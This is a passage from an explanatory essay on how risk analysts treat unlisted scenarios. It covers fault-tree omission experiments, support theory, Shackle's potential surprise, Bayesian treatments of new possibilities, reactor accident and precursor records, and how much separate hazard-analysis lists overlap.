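That result isn't surprising, because dividing the PRA's 0.1 by the completeness factor of 0.3 gives 0.33, which is close to the prior. With a completeness factor of 0.8, the PRA alone would have given a total of about 0.125 and lowered the estimate considerably. This method doesn't rely on a count that is zero by construction, but its answer is only as reliable as the completeness factor, and the value of 0.3 comes from much the same record of rockets as the margins.

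It has two practical advantages over a fixed margin. Successful flights can reduce the estimate for unknown causes, even when they hardly affect the estimate for known ones. Analysts can also add an "other causes" entry at every level of a fault tree, instead of only once at the end of the list. The tank would then have separate entries for unknown ways the sensor could fail and unknown ways liquid could get in, so the company could see where testing would help most.

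### Do unknown scenarios affect every option alike?

We can also use NASA's ratios to test Kaplan and Garrick's reply to their imaginary critic, that missing scenarios can't count against one option because every alternative has them too. The ratios range from 0 to 9 depending on how familiar a system is and how it was developed.

Suppose a space agency can launch a crew on an old rocket that has flown 150 times or on a new one built with new technology under heavy time pressure. The chance of losing the crew in the PRAs is 1 in 200 for the old rocket and 1 in 400 for the new one. The old rocket has a margin ratio of 0, which leaves its risk at 1 in 200. The new one has a ratio of 4, which raises its risk to 1 in 80, two and a half times that of the old rocket.

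The reply does hold when the two options being ranked are equally unfamiliar. If both rockets were new and both risks had to be multiplied by five, the safer rocket would still rank ahead.

Even then, the best decision can change, because the benefits and costs don't grow along with the risks. Suppose two new designs have calculated risks of 1 in 200 and 1 in 400 for a single flight, a failure would cost $200 million, and the safer design costs an extra $1 million per flight. On the calculated figures, the safer design avoids an average loss of $500,000 per flight, so it isn't worth the extra money. If the true risks are five times higher for both, it avoids $2.5 million and is worth buying. The decision whether to fly at all can change too, because benefits that justify a 1 in 200 risk may not justify a 1 in 40 risk.

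Kaplan and Garrick were still partly right, because the critic can't treat the alternative to a reactor as free of unknown scenarios. Even an option with a long record can change in ways that make the record misleading, as the Shuttle's foam did. But each option needs its own residual category and estimate. The estimate is hardest to make for the least familiar option, because the NASA ratios come from systems with comparable predecessors, and a wholly new technology may not have any.

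## What are the objections to putting a probability on unknown scenarios?

When a technology has no record of surprises to count, an analyst has to rely on people's judgement of how much probability to give the "other" category. Psychologists have found that people tend to give it much less than their answers to other questions imply. The economist G. L. S. Shackle raised a more basic objection, which would apply even if people's judgement were perfect. He thought scenarios nobody has identified shouldn't get a probability at all.

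### The car that won't start

The best-known experiments are in *Fault trees* (1978), by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein. According to their *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), they showed college students a fault tree of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh called "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. Other students got a "pruned" tree without three of the named branches. The instructions warned both groups that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

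Cars fail for the same reasons whichever tree a student sees. If the students whose tree lacked some branches had allowed for them, they would have added to "other" the share that the full-tree group gave to those branches, but they added less than half of it.

| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" if the whole share had moved | "Other" as judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
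| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Students assigned most of the missing share to the branches that were still shown. Those in the first row attributed 43% of failures to the battery, compared with 26% in the full-tree group.

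The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. The mechanics seem to have done a little better than that. They moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", while students with the same pruned tree moved only 16%. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree, so the comparison is rough.

A second study got the same result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree judged starting failures of all kinds to be less likely. An analyst who forgets a branch may therefore underestimate the total risk as well as misjudge what contributes to it.

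The experiments show that people's estimates are inconsistent, but not which estimates are right. The 46.8% comes from the other group's estimates, not from garage records. The full-tree group may have overrated some causes because those causes were listed. *Fault trees* gives some reason to suspect this, since people judged a branch more important when it was split in two.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate three possible explanations. People may not think of the missing causes (availability). They may think of them but file them under a remaining branch (ambiguity), for example by treating a faulty starter as battery trouble. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). The second would worry a risk analyst least, because the cause would still be counted somewhere. The third could be a serious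 problem in a professional assessment, whose readers have good reason to trust its authors.

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed another explanation in 2005, arguing that people start by dividing the probability equally among the categories they are shown and then adjust too little. If so, an expert who sees fifty named scenarios and one category marked "other" will start at about 2% for "other", whether the technology is a garden pump or a new kind of reactor.

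### Support theory and its remedies

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler put these findings into a general theory in *Support Theory* (1994). They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a level of support, s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

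P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A can happen in two ways, A_1 and A_2, then usually

s(A) ≤ s(A_1 or A_2) ≤ s(A_1) + s(A_2)

Mentioning the two ways, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, therefore tends to raise the support for A. Suppose the tank from the earlier sections has overflowed. "The sensor failed" has a support of 6 and "something else happened" has a support of 2, so the second gets a probability of 25%. If the analyst replaces the second description with "a valve leaked, a switch stuck, someone left a hose running, or something else happened", its support might rise to 4 and its probability to 40%, even though nothing about the tank has changed.

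Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the effect among doctors. They asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford to estimate the probabilities of possible diagnoses for a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half saw a list with gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and the rest saw a list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The first group gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. The second group gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined average of 69%, although together they covered the same possibilities. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% in the first group and 16% in the second.

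Appendicitis is a textbook cause of pain in that part of the body, so most of these doctors had probably thought of it. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest that naming a possibility can make it more prominent even for someone who already has it in mind. A team may therefore believe that it has allowed for a scenario under "other" when the scenario has had little effect on the probability it assigned to that category.

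Probability estimates can look consistent and still depend on how the scenarios are described. When one group of medical students judged a patient's chance of surviving a hospital stay and another judged the chance of dying, the averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to almost 100%. Likewise, an engineer who gives 90% to the listed scenarios and 10% to "other" has obeyed the rules of probability, but the 10% may double once somebody names a few of the scenarios it contains.

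Tversky and Koehler found that the effect is weaker when people judge frequencies instead of probabilities. Asking "how many times in 100?" might therefore reduce the effect, but it can't eliminate it, because people in the car experiments answered in that form and still showed the effect.

Redelmeier and colleagues recommend unpacking broad categories and comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. This is good advice for the part of "other" that someone can describe, but unpacking can also distort the estimate. Steven Sloman, Yuval Rottenstreich and colleagues found in 2004 that unpacking a category into atypical examples can lower its judged probability. Slovic and colleagues worry about the opposite error. An engineer who goes through all the improbable ways radioactive waste could escape from a salt bed may leave the audience thinking an escape is more likely than they had realised.

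The larger limitation is that nobody can unpack scenarios that nobody has thought of. The missing branches in the car experiment were ordinary faults any mechanic could have named. But the scenarios left in the residual category after a thorough search are still described by one vague phrase, and people underestimate the probability of things described vaguely.

Multiplying the experts' figure by two or three may not correct it. The judged figures for "other" in the car experiments were too low by factors of 2.1 to 3.3, but the right correction for car trouble may be wrong for a reactor. Those factors also assume that the full-tree group's figure for "other" was correct, when it may also have been too low. Asking for a wide range instead of a single number doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give ranges they are 98% sure contain the true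 value, it lies outside them 20% to 50% of the time.

Where failure records exist, they are a safer basis for estimates because they include failures from causes that nobody foresaw. In 1980 Slovic and colleagues put the failure rate of new dams at about 1 in 300 when the reservoir first fills.

### Shackle's potential surprise

Shackle agreed that a list of possibilities needs a "residual hypothesis" to cover the unknown ones. But he considered it an "insidious fallacy" to think that adding one solves the problem for an analyst who still uses probabilities. No evidence determines how much probability the residual should get, and because probabilities must add up to 1, that amount limits how much can later be assigned to possibilities identified within it.

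In *Potential surprise theory as a theoretical and practical cornerstone*, Derbyshire (2026) applies this objection to Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. He borrows an example from Feduzi and Runde to show the difficulty for Bayesian methods. Someone is estimating the proportion of red balls in an urn that she believes contains only red and black ones, and she draws a yellow ball. She had given yellow a prior probability of zero, so applying Bayes' theorem means dividing zero by zero. She has to write a new list of colours, choose new priors and start again, and she'll have to do the same if the next ball is green.

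Derbyshire distinguishes two sources of such surprises. Some scenarios are possible all along, but the analyst doesn't see them when writing the list. Others arise from the response to the analysis. If a central bank identifies a financial risk and regulates it, banks may look for a way round the rules and create a new risk. A more careful search could find a hidden scenario such as a leaking valve, but it might not help much with scenarios that the response creates.

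Shackle proposed measuring disbelief instead. The decision maker rates how surprising each outcome would be, given how the world looks now. Zero means the outcome seems perfectly possible, and the top of the scale, say 10, means it seems impossible. Several rival outcomes can all score zero, because finding one of them unsurprising doesn't make the others more surprising. The surprise value of "A or B" is the lower of the values for A and B, and at least one outcome in a complete list must score zero.

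This example compares the two measures before and after an analyst discovers that the tank's supply valve can leak. The analyst allows 1 overflow per 1,000 fills for unknown causes both before and after the discovery.

| Outcome of a fill | Per 1,000 fills, before | After | Share of overflows, before | After | Surprise, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal fill | 998 | 996 | | | 0 | 0 |
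| Overflow, sensor fails and operator misses alarm | 1 | 1 | 50% | 25% | 5 | 5 |
| Overflow, supply valve leaks | Not listed | 2 | Not listed | 50% | Not listed | 4 |
| Overflow, other causes | 1 | 1 | 50% | 25% | 4 | 4 |

The sensor's share of overflows falls by half even though the sensor is as unreliable as before. Its surprise value stays at 5. Derbyshire worries that policymakers will pay less attention to a serious scenario when its probability falls in this way. Derbyshire accepts that the discovery might change the surprise value of an old scenario, but only if it changes the reasons for believing that scenario possible.

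This is a problem for a list of shares, which have to total 100%, but much less of one for the risk triplets. In the table, the number of sensor overflows per 1,000 fills doesn't change, because the new scenario takes its probability from the normal fills. A risk assessment normally includes a large category for success, and new failures can take their probability from it.

Sometimes the old probabilities should change anyway. Suppose the company's records show 3 overflows per 1,000 fills, and the analyst had attributed all of them to the sensor. If the valve causes 2 of the 3, the estimate for the sensor was too high. The analyst has to lower it because the probabilities for the separate causes must add up to the total. With surprise values, the analyst could keep the old sensor estimate alongside the new one for the valve.

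Rating the residual category is also more error-prone under Shackle's measure than Derbyshire suggests. The category can't be more surprising than the least surprising scenario inside it. If the analyst gave "other causes" an 8 and the leaking valve turned out to deserve a 4, then the 8 was too high. People who underrate the probability of vague categories may well overrate their surprise too. The analyst could avoid this error by always giving the residual a zero, because unforeseen events are always possible, but then the rating would be the same for a garden pump as for a new reactor.

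### Choosing by the most striking outcomes

In potential surprise theory, the decision maker also judges each option by the gain and the loss that stand out most, given their size and how surprising they would be, instead of the usual average over all outcomes. In Derbyshire's example, an entrepreneur considering a $5,000 investment focuses on a gain of $25,000, with a surprise value of about 4, and a loss of $10,000, with a surprise value of about 3. The entrepreneur finds such a pair for each possible investment and chooses the investment with the most attractive trade-off.

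Derbyshire thinks this focus on extremes might have led the British government to impose a strict quarantine earlier in 2020, instead of waiting for models of the pandemic's spread. But quarantine also had an alarming worst case, in lost output, and the theory leaves the decision maker to weigh the two. Derbyshire notes that Shackle never dealt with outcomes measured in different units, such as deaths and national income.

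An unknown scenario also has no describable loss, so it's unclear how it could ever be the most striking outcome. The decision maker can easily keep a residual on the list, but it may not affect the choice.

There is better evidence for surprise as a prompt for imagination. In a randomised trial by Derbyshire and colleagues, people gave more extreme values when asked for surprising ones than when asked for "extreme, yet still probable" ones. Derbyshire says this wasn't a direct test of Shackle's theory, but it suggests the word "probable" discourages people from thinking about extremes.

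*Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* (Derbyshire, 2016) reports that Shackle saw an "essential unity" between his ideas and the scenario planning at Royal Dutch Shell. Shell's planners judged scenarios by plausibility rather than probability, and one of their scenarios described an oil crisis before the crises of the 1970s. This is encouraging for the approach, but a company that writes many scenarios will sometimes get one right, and people are more likely to remember that one.

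Derbyshire doesn't want potential surprise to replace risk analysis. An analyst could ask "what would surprise you?" while searching for scenarios and still use probabilities when adding the scenarios up.

### What probabilists do with a new possibility

Several philosophers and economists have tried to allow for new possibilities while still using probability. The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony wrote in 1970 about a "catch-all", the hypothesis that none of the named hypotheses is true. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed the idea in 2016 as "open-minded Bayesianism". They represent the catch-all by a set of probability assignments, so nobody has to give it a single probability. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed "reverse Bayesianism", which originally had no catch-all.

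Suppose someone investigating an overflow thinks the sensor is twice as likely as the pump's switch to be the cause. A colleague then points out that the supply valve might have leaked.

| Approach | Before | After | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayesian updating | Sensor 67%, switch 33% | No answer | The valve had no prior, so the investigator starts again |
| Catch-all | Sensor 60%, switch 30%, other 10% | Sensor 60%, switch 30%, valve 8%, other 2% | The valve takes its probability from "other" |
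| Open-minded Bayesianism | Sensor to switch 2:1, no single figure for "other" | Sensor to switch still 2:1, "other" split into the valve and a new "other" | Old hypotheses keep their ratios |
| Reverse Bayesianism | Sensor 67%, switch 33% | Sensor 40%, switch 20%, valve 40% | Old possibilities shrink by the same factor |

The catch-all works as long as it is large enough. In the example, the valve couldn't get more than the catch-all's 10%, however plausible it seemed. The philosopher John Earman pointed out in 1992 that if each new theory takes its probability from what remains, later ones get less and less. If each takes half of what is left, the fifth starts with only 0.3%, simply because four others were proposed first.

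Reverse Bayesianism avoids this, but it doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get, so the 40% for the valve is the investigator's own judgement. The rule also doesn't show beforehand that something might be missing. Karni and Vierø addressed that in a 2017 paper about decision makers who know they may be unaware of some consequences, and allowing for those consequences brings back a residual.

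Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that rationality doesn't always require you to keep the old ratios between probabilities when a new possibility comes up. In one of their examples, you see your partner going into your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. An affair should now seem less likely relative to an innocent friendship, even though you had considered both from the start.

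The same can happen with the tank. As before, the sensor fails in 1 fill in 100, and the tank then overflows 1 time in 10. With a working sensor, the analyst expects an overflow only 1 time in 10,000. One morning the floor is wet. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the sensor has failed is

(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001) = 0.91

The analyst then learns that the valve can leak, which causes an overflow in 1 fill in 500 even when the sensor works. The chance of a wet floor with a working sensor is now about 0.0021, and the probability of a failed sensor falls to about one in three. The ratio of "failed" to "working" has changed from about 10:1 to 1:2, even though both were on the original list.

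A defender of fixed ratios could reply that one ratio still holds. The odds of a failed sensor were 1 to 99 before anyone saw the floor, and the valve doesn't change that, so the analyst should keep those odds and reconsider what the wet floor means. This works here because the analyst can separate the earlier belief from the evidence. But Steele and Stefánsson argue that the boundary between old and new commitments is often blurred, so there may be no clear set of beliefs to hold fixed.

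The practical advice for a risk analyst is to check the existing scenarios whenever a new one appears, instead of just adding a row for it or scaling down all the existing probabilities. The replies answer only part of Shackle's objection. They show how to revise probabilities in an orderly way after someone identifies a new scenario, but they don't give a well-supported probability for the residual beforehand.

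### What would be lost without addition?

Abandoning additive probabilities would solve that problem, but it would also rule out calculating an expected loss, which is the sum Σ p_i x_i over all scenarios. In the earlier example with costs, leaks from the tank's valve averaged $41.20 per fill, or about $15,000 a year with one fill a day. The owner can compare that directly with the price of a better valve. If the owner knew only that the worst plausible leak would cost $50,000 and had a surprise value of 4, it would be hard to say whether $5,000 or $30,000 a year was too much to pay for one.

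Surprise values also don't accumulate across scenarios. Suppose a company fills 1,000 separate tanks a day, each with a 3 in 1,000 chance of overflowing. The chance of at least one overflow is about 95%. But if an overflow at each tank has a surprise value of 4, an overflow in at least one of them also has a value of 4. For the same reason, Shackle's measure cannot show that many small omissions can add up to a large risk.

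Shackle could fairly answer that his theory was never meant for tanks, since he developed it for decisions that nobody can repeat and accepted probability for events that come in long series. Risk assessments often involve both repeated events and one-time decisions. A reactor fleet accumulates thousands of similar years of operation, while the decision to build the first reactor of a new type happens once. Regulators may still want to hold that first reactor to a limit stated as a frequency per year, which can't be compared with a surprise value.

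It is also hard to know what a surprise value means to someone else. In *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, Flage, Aven and colleagues describe a standard for probability in which someone who gives an event a 30% chance is as uncertain about it as about drawing a red ball from an urn where 30% of the balls are red. They report that a main objection to the alternatives to probability is that they lack such an interpretation. Shackle's scale has no equivalent of the urn, and Derbyshire considers this absence appropriate for a purely subjective measure. It may be acceptable when one person both judges and decides, but Flage and colleagues point out that in most risk assessments analysts make the judgements and someone else has to use them.

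They don't think a single probability is always enough either. A 30% based on good data and a 30% based on guesswork look the same, so they want analysts to also report the knowledge behind each number. They also discuss giving a lower and an upper probability when the evidence is too weak for one exact figure. These bounds seem to fit the residual category better than a precise probability or a surprise value, since the analyst can still add them to the probabilities of the other scenarios.

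The decision may not require an exact figure. The plant in the earlier safety example passes as long as unlisted scenarios add less than 0.007 serious accidents per year, so experts who estimate 0.001 and experts who estimate 0.004 can agree that it passes. But if their estimates are too low by a factor of three, as some of the students' were for the car, the estimate of 0.004 should have been 0.012, and the plant fails.

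## How complete have past scenario lists turned out to be?

Analysts have been assessing reactors since the 1970s, long enough to compare some of their scenario lists with what later happened. Garrick, who co-wrote the 1981 definition, gave a keynote address to fellow risk analysts titled *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences* (2018). In it, he acknowledges that one criticism of quantitative risk analysis "stands out over all others": the assessments are not complete.

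Garrick's examples come mainly from nuclear power, which has used the method most. The owner of a $10 billion plant should want to know about health effects and contaminated land outside the plant, accidents at several reactors on one site, sabotage, and what happens if the roads, power lines and emergency services fail at the same time as the plant. Garrick wants analysts to describe how operators could stop an accident partway through as carefully as they describe the accident itself. He also wants the main model to include earthquakes and floods as initiating events, instead of leaving them to separate studies.

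Garrick says analysts know how to do all this but choose not to, because regulations don't require it and too many managers think compliance is enough. His own work supports him on accidents at multiple units. In 1983 he co-wrote a study of the Seabrook plant with a section on the risk of a two-unit station, yet 35 years later he was still asking for such accidents to be covered.

But Garrick can name everything on this list, so these are known omissions that more money and effort could fix. He says much less about scenarios nobody has identified, though one of his proposals might help with those too. He wants computer simulations that follow the equipment, software and operators through time. A simulation can produce sequences that nobody drew on a tree, but only from behaviour that somebody has programmed into it.

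Completeness uncertainty is the uncertainty that comes from scenarios or effects left out of a risk model, knowingly or not. The NRC says in its answers to common questions about PRA that analysts typically don't quantify it.

### Three reactor accidents

An accident can discredit a risk assessment because the scenario was missing from its list, was listed with too low a frequency, or was listed but ignored by people who could have acted on it. The list is incomplete only in the first case.

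In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the foam around some cables. The fire disabled much of the plant's safety equipment. The draft of the Reactor Safety Study had left such fires out of its total, and the final version contained what the NRC calls "only a cursory analysis" of the fire's implications. Analysts then developed detailed fire models and used them in studies of the Zion and Indian Point plants in the early 1980s. This was an ordinary kind of incompleteness, in which nobody had worked out the consequences of a hazard that everyone knew about.

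The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island is harder to classify, because the scenario list was complete at the level of "small loss of coolant" but not at the level of what the operators did. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while the standard readings made the system appear to be overfilling (EPRI Journal, 1980). The operators therefore cut back the emergency cooling. The Reactor Safety Study had already warned, against the prevailing view, that small leaks could contribute more to risk than the large pipe breaks that designers planned for. In a memo titled *Interim Research Information Letter 136 Accident Sequence Precursor Program*, the NRC's research director, Minogue (1983), concludes that a PRA could readily have predicted which functions and systems would fail. But PRAs did not model well an operator who does the wrong thing, as opposed to one who fails to do the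 right thing.

The valve failure itself should not have surprised anyone. A table attached to Minogue's memo includes relief valves that stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in September 1977 and at the Three Mile Island reactor itself on 29 March 1978, the day after it first started up and almost exactly a year before the accident.

The tsunami that hit the Fukushima plant in 2011 was already a known scenario, so adding "large tsunami" to the list would have changed nothing. In 2008, the plant owner's engineers had calculated that a large offshore earthquake could send a wave of more than 15 metres to the site, which was prepared for about 6 metres. Managers doubted the assumptions and asked for more research, and the company had built no new defences against such a wave when the tsunami came.

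Other parts of the accident do look like omissions. Garrick attributes the loss of cooling at Unit 1 to a failure to understand how its valves would behave when the plant was badly degraded. Three reactors also melted down in the same accident. One American response to Fukushima was to require plants to consider accidents at several units (Apostolakis, 2014, *Beware of the Assumptions*, a talk by an NRC commissioner). A single accident can therefore combine a hazard people ignored with details they never modelled.

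Analysts found one major omission without an accident to reveal it. Around 1990, a French study looked at reactors that were shut down or running at low power, which earlier PRAs had largely left out. The NRC reports that, under some conditions, core damage could be about as frequent in these states as at full power. The tank's analyst made the same mistake by ending S0 when the pump stopped.

### Evidence from near misses

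Three accidents are too few to show how often lists fall short, so analysts also study precursors, which are events that did not damage a reactor core but would have if more had gone wrong. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, give the example of Fukushima Daini, about 12 kilometres from the plant that melted down. The same earthquake and tsunami hit it, but one of its four outside power lines survived, and its operators prevented core damage.

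The Lewis committee's review helped prompt the first large search for precursors, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982). Minarick and Kukielka screened about 19,400 reports that American plants had filed between 1969 and 1979, examined 529 in detail and kept 169 as precursors.

They then drew event trees for each precursor. If an initiating event had occurred, they estimated the chance that the remaining safeguards would fail. If a safety system had been out of action without an accident, they estimated the chance of an initiating event during that time. They classed 52 precursors as significant because the estimated chance of severe core damage was at least about 1 in 1,000. About 38% of these involved human error.

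Combining the results gave a frequency of severe core damage between 1.7 × 10⁻³ and 4.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, which is 34 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate for core melts. The comparison is slightly unfair because a core can be severely damaged without melting, and because Three Mile Island alone accounted for about half of the new figure.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after Three Mile Island, replied that the estimate was 30 times too high. It argued that the event trees left out useful equipment and that operators deserved more credit for improvising. It also allowed for repairs and improvements made since the events. Minogue estimated that comparable calculations differed by a factor of 4 to 7. He also pointed out that INPO had extended the operating record from 432 reactor-years to about 1,500 without looking for precursors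 in the extra years.

The two sides assigned very different weights to the three most serious events:

| Event | Chance of severe core damage, precursor study | Chance of severe core damage, INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Browns Ferry fire, 1975 | 0.39 | 0.0036 |
| Rancho Seco instrument failure, 1978 | 0.25 | 0.00036 |

The core at Three Mile Island was damaged, so INPO's 0.27 comes only from spreading one accident over the longer record. The other two rows show real disagreement. Both sides knew what had burned at Browns Ferry, but their estimates of how close the fire came to causing a disaster differ by a factor of more than 100.

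The Reactor Safety Study eventually estimated about 10⁻⁵ core melts per reactor-year from such a fire at Browns Ferry. This estimate is hard to judge because INPO and the precursor study give such different chances of core damage. One fire in 432 reactor-years, multiplied by INPO's chance, gives 8 × 10⁻⁶, close to the Reactor Safety Study's figure. The precursor study's chance gives 9 × 10⁻⁴, about 90 times that figure. So when the Reactor Safety Study added the missing scenario, the frequency it gave was either roughly right or far too low.

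The event at the Rancho Seco reactor in California is probably the best candidate for a whole class of scenarios missing from past lists. A dropped light bulb knocked out the power to some instruments, and the reactor cooled too fast. Rapid cooling under high pressure can crack a reactor vessel, and Minogue says this was arguably a class of accident that PRAs had not treated before. But a missing scenario can add little to the total risk. According to the NRC, later PRAs found that the risk of such cracking was much lower than people had estimated, and the NRC then allowed plants to use a less strict standard.

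Minogue considers the precursor results, with the three events in the table removed, "not inconsistent" with the PRAs published by then, which averaged about 3 × 10⁻⁴ per year. He removes the events because the industry had fixed the problems behind them. That may be sensible for estimating future risk, but it is a poor way to judge completeness because it discards the cases in which the PRAs had done worst.

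The precursors also suggest that analysts were fairly good at listing what could fail but worse at seeing how failures could combine. Many of Minarick and Kukielka's frequencies for initiating events and system failures agreed with the Reactor Safety Study to within a factor of 10. Minogue attributes much of the remaining disagreement about core damage to several parts failing from one cause and to subtle interactions between systems, which PRAs at the time could not model. In a preliminary look at 1980 and 1981, he found that the eight most serious precursors all belonged to known classes of accident but included unusual failures and interactions.

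Wheatley and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the NRC's PRA models had not captured 30% of American precursors between 2000 and 2010. This is among the most direct measurements of incompleteness available. The share of risk that was missing could have been higher or lower than 30%, because one precursor can be hundreds of times more dangerous than another.

Precursor studies can miss scenarios too, because analysts use event trees to work out how close each event came to core damage, and a path missing from the trees is missing from the result. The trees can also be wrong. After the operator of the small La Crosse reactor pointed out mistakes about its equipment, one precursor's estimated chance of core damage fell from 0.018 to about 0.00012. In *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), a separate team at Minarick and Kukielka's own firm, advise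 against treating the combined figure as an exact frequency. They think precursors are more useful for finding sequences and dependencies that PRAs have overlooked, which seems right.

### Do reactor accidents happen more often than predicted?

Core damage frequency can also be estimated from accidents alone, without near misses. Wheatley and colleagues count five damaged cores in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That gives a frequency of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with a 95% confidence interval from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. Recent PRAs for American plants give an average of about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

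Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, uses Bayesian methods to compare the accident record with the industry's predictions. He concludes that the accidents so far rule out those predictions with very high confidence, and that this holds even if safety standards varied over time and between regions. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that statistical studies have almost universally found that PRAs dramatically underestimate the risk.

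The mismatch looks worse the lower the predicted core-damage frequency. If every reactor had a frequency of 10⁻⁵, the chance of three or more separate accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be about 1 in 2,000, counting Fukushima once. At the American average, it would be about 1 in 30, which still casts some doubt on the prediction but is far from conclusive.

Apostolakis rejects the comparison because dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors, old and new, as interchangeable. He draws an analogy with US presidents. Four assassinations in 211 years give a yearly risk of 1.9%, about 48 times that of a firefighter, but nobody would use this figure for a modern president. After Three Mile Island, American plants got better cooling systems, new operator training and different staffing, so he argues that the accident is weak evidence of how often today's plants will fail.

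The American record alone is weak evidence. One damaged core in 3,839 reactor-years gives a mean of 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, more than five times the average PRA figure, but the 90% range of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ easily includes that average. Even if the PRAs had been exactly right, the chance of at least one accident would have been about one in six.

Apostolakis's objection is a good one for judging how safe a particular reactor is today, but it is less reassuring about completeness. If the industry fixes the cause of each accident and then stops counting it, the record will always seem to support the current list. The residual category whose count is always zero has the same problem. Some of the fixes probably also reduce unknown risks, since a better-trained operator may cope with an accident that nobody foresaw. The record can't show how much they help until more time has passed.

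Wheatley and colleagues offer some support for the modern figures. Their precursor-based estimate for American plants falls by about two orders of magnitude after Three Mile Island, to below 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, which is consistent with current PRAs. But they warn that the estimate assumes the precursor analysis is complete and may miss very rare accidents beyond what the plants were designed for.

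Modern lists are longer. The PRA for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has more than 200 initiating events, including a solar storm, and 21,730 basic events such as component failures and human errors. Yet the average American estimate today is about the same as the Reactor Safety Study's. The NRC calls the similarity largely coincidental, because the study did not quantify the contributions of earthquakes, fires and floods, which recent PRAs include. The similarity of the totals after forty years is therefore not evidence that the original list was complete.

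Even a clear excess of accidents would not show how many scenarios were missing, because accidents from known scenarios count too. Fukushima raises the observed frequency as much as a complete surprise would have, although the plant's operator had calculated such a tsunami in advance. The Space Shuttle's two fatal accidents also came from known problems.

### Two lists for the same system

Checking a scenario list against actual accidents takes decades, but researchers can have several teams analyse the same system and compare their lists straight away. Some of the clearest results come from hospitals. In *Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?* (2009), Shebl, Franklin and Barber had two groups at the same hospital apply FMEA separately to the use of two antibiotics. Only 17% of the failures appeared on both lists. The groups used the same method, so the differences must have come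 from the people and how their discussions went.

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts et al., 2014) compared a version of FMEA for healthcare with a structured series of "what if" questions at a clinic for patients taking blood-thinning drugs. The FMEA workshop listed 72 risks and the "what if" workshop 61, and each method missed more than half of what the other found. The results also overlapped little with the risks the clinic already knew about from incident investigations and staff interviews.

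The overlap between two lists can be used to estimate what both of them missed, much as ecologists estimate a fish population by catching, marking and releasing some fish and then catching more. If the lists have n₁ and n₂ entries and share m, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The clinic's two lists had at most 30 risks in common. With 30 in common, they would contain 103 different risks, and the estimated total would be 61 × 72 / 30, or about 146, so at least 40 would still be missing. The formula assumes that the searches are independent and every risk is equally easy to find. Obvious risks tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. Two descriptions of the same risk may also fail to match, which makes it too high.

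Engineers have run similar comparisons with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). This method, described in Leveson's handbook, looks for unsafe control actions as well as broken parts. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students apply STPA, FMEA and fault trees to three systems, including a train door controller. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements but took longer. Sulaman and colleagues (2019) applied FMEA and STPA to the same collision-avoidance system for cars and got broadly similar results. Neither study gives much reason to think one method can replace the others.

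Researchers have also begun to use language models for hazard analysis. Qi and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to carry out STPA on an emergency braking system and an electricity management system. They found it too unreliable to use alone, but thought it might outperform human experts if people designed their collaboration with it carefully. Current models are far more capable, so this result is weak evidence of how many hazards they would find now. A model could also produce several lists with little effort, but lists from the same model might all miss the same hazards, so close agreement between them would be weak evidence that they were complete.

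All these comparisons need a reference list, which is usually everything that any of the teams found. The clinic's FMEA workshop found 72 of 103 known risks, or 70%, but only 49% if the true total was 146. Asking more teams to analyse the clinic would probably lengthen the reference list and lower the percentage again, even though the workshop's findings would be unchanged. Later accidents and near misses make a better reference because they don't come from the teams' own analyses, though they leave out scenarios that haven't happened yet.

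## What do safety assessors show when they cannot show completeness?

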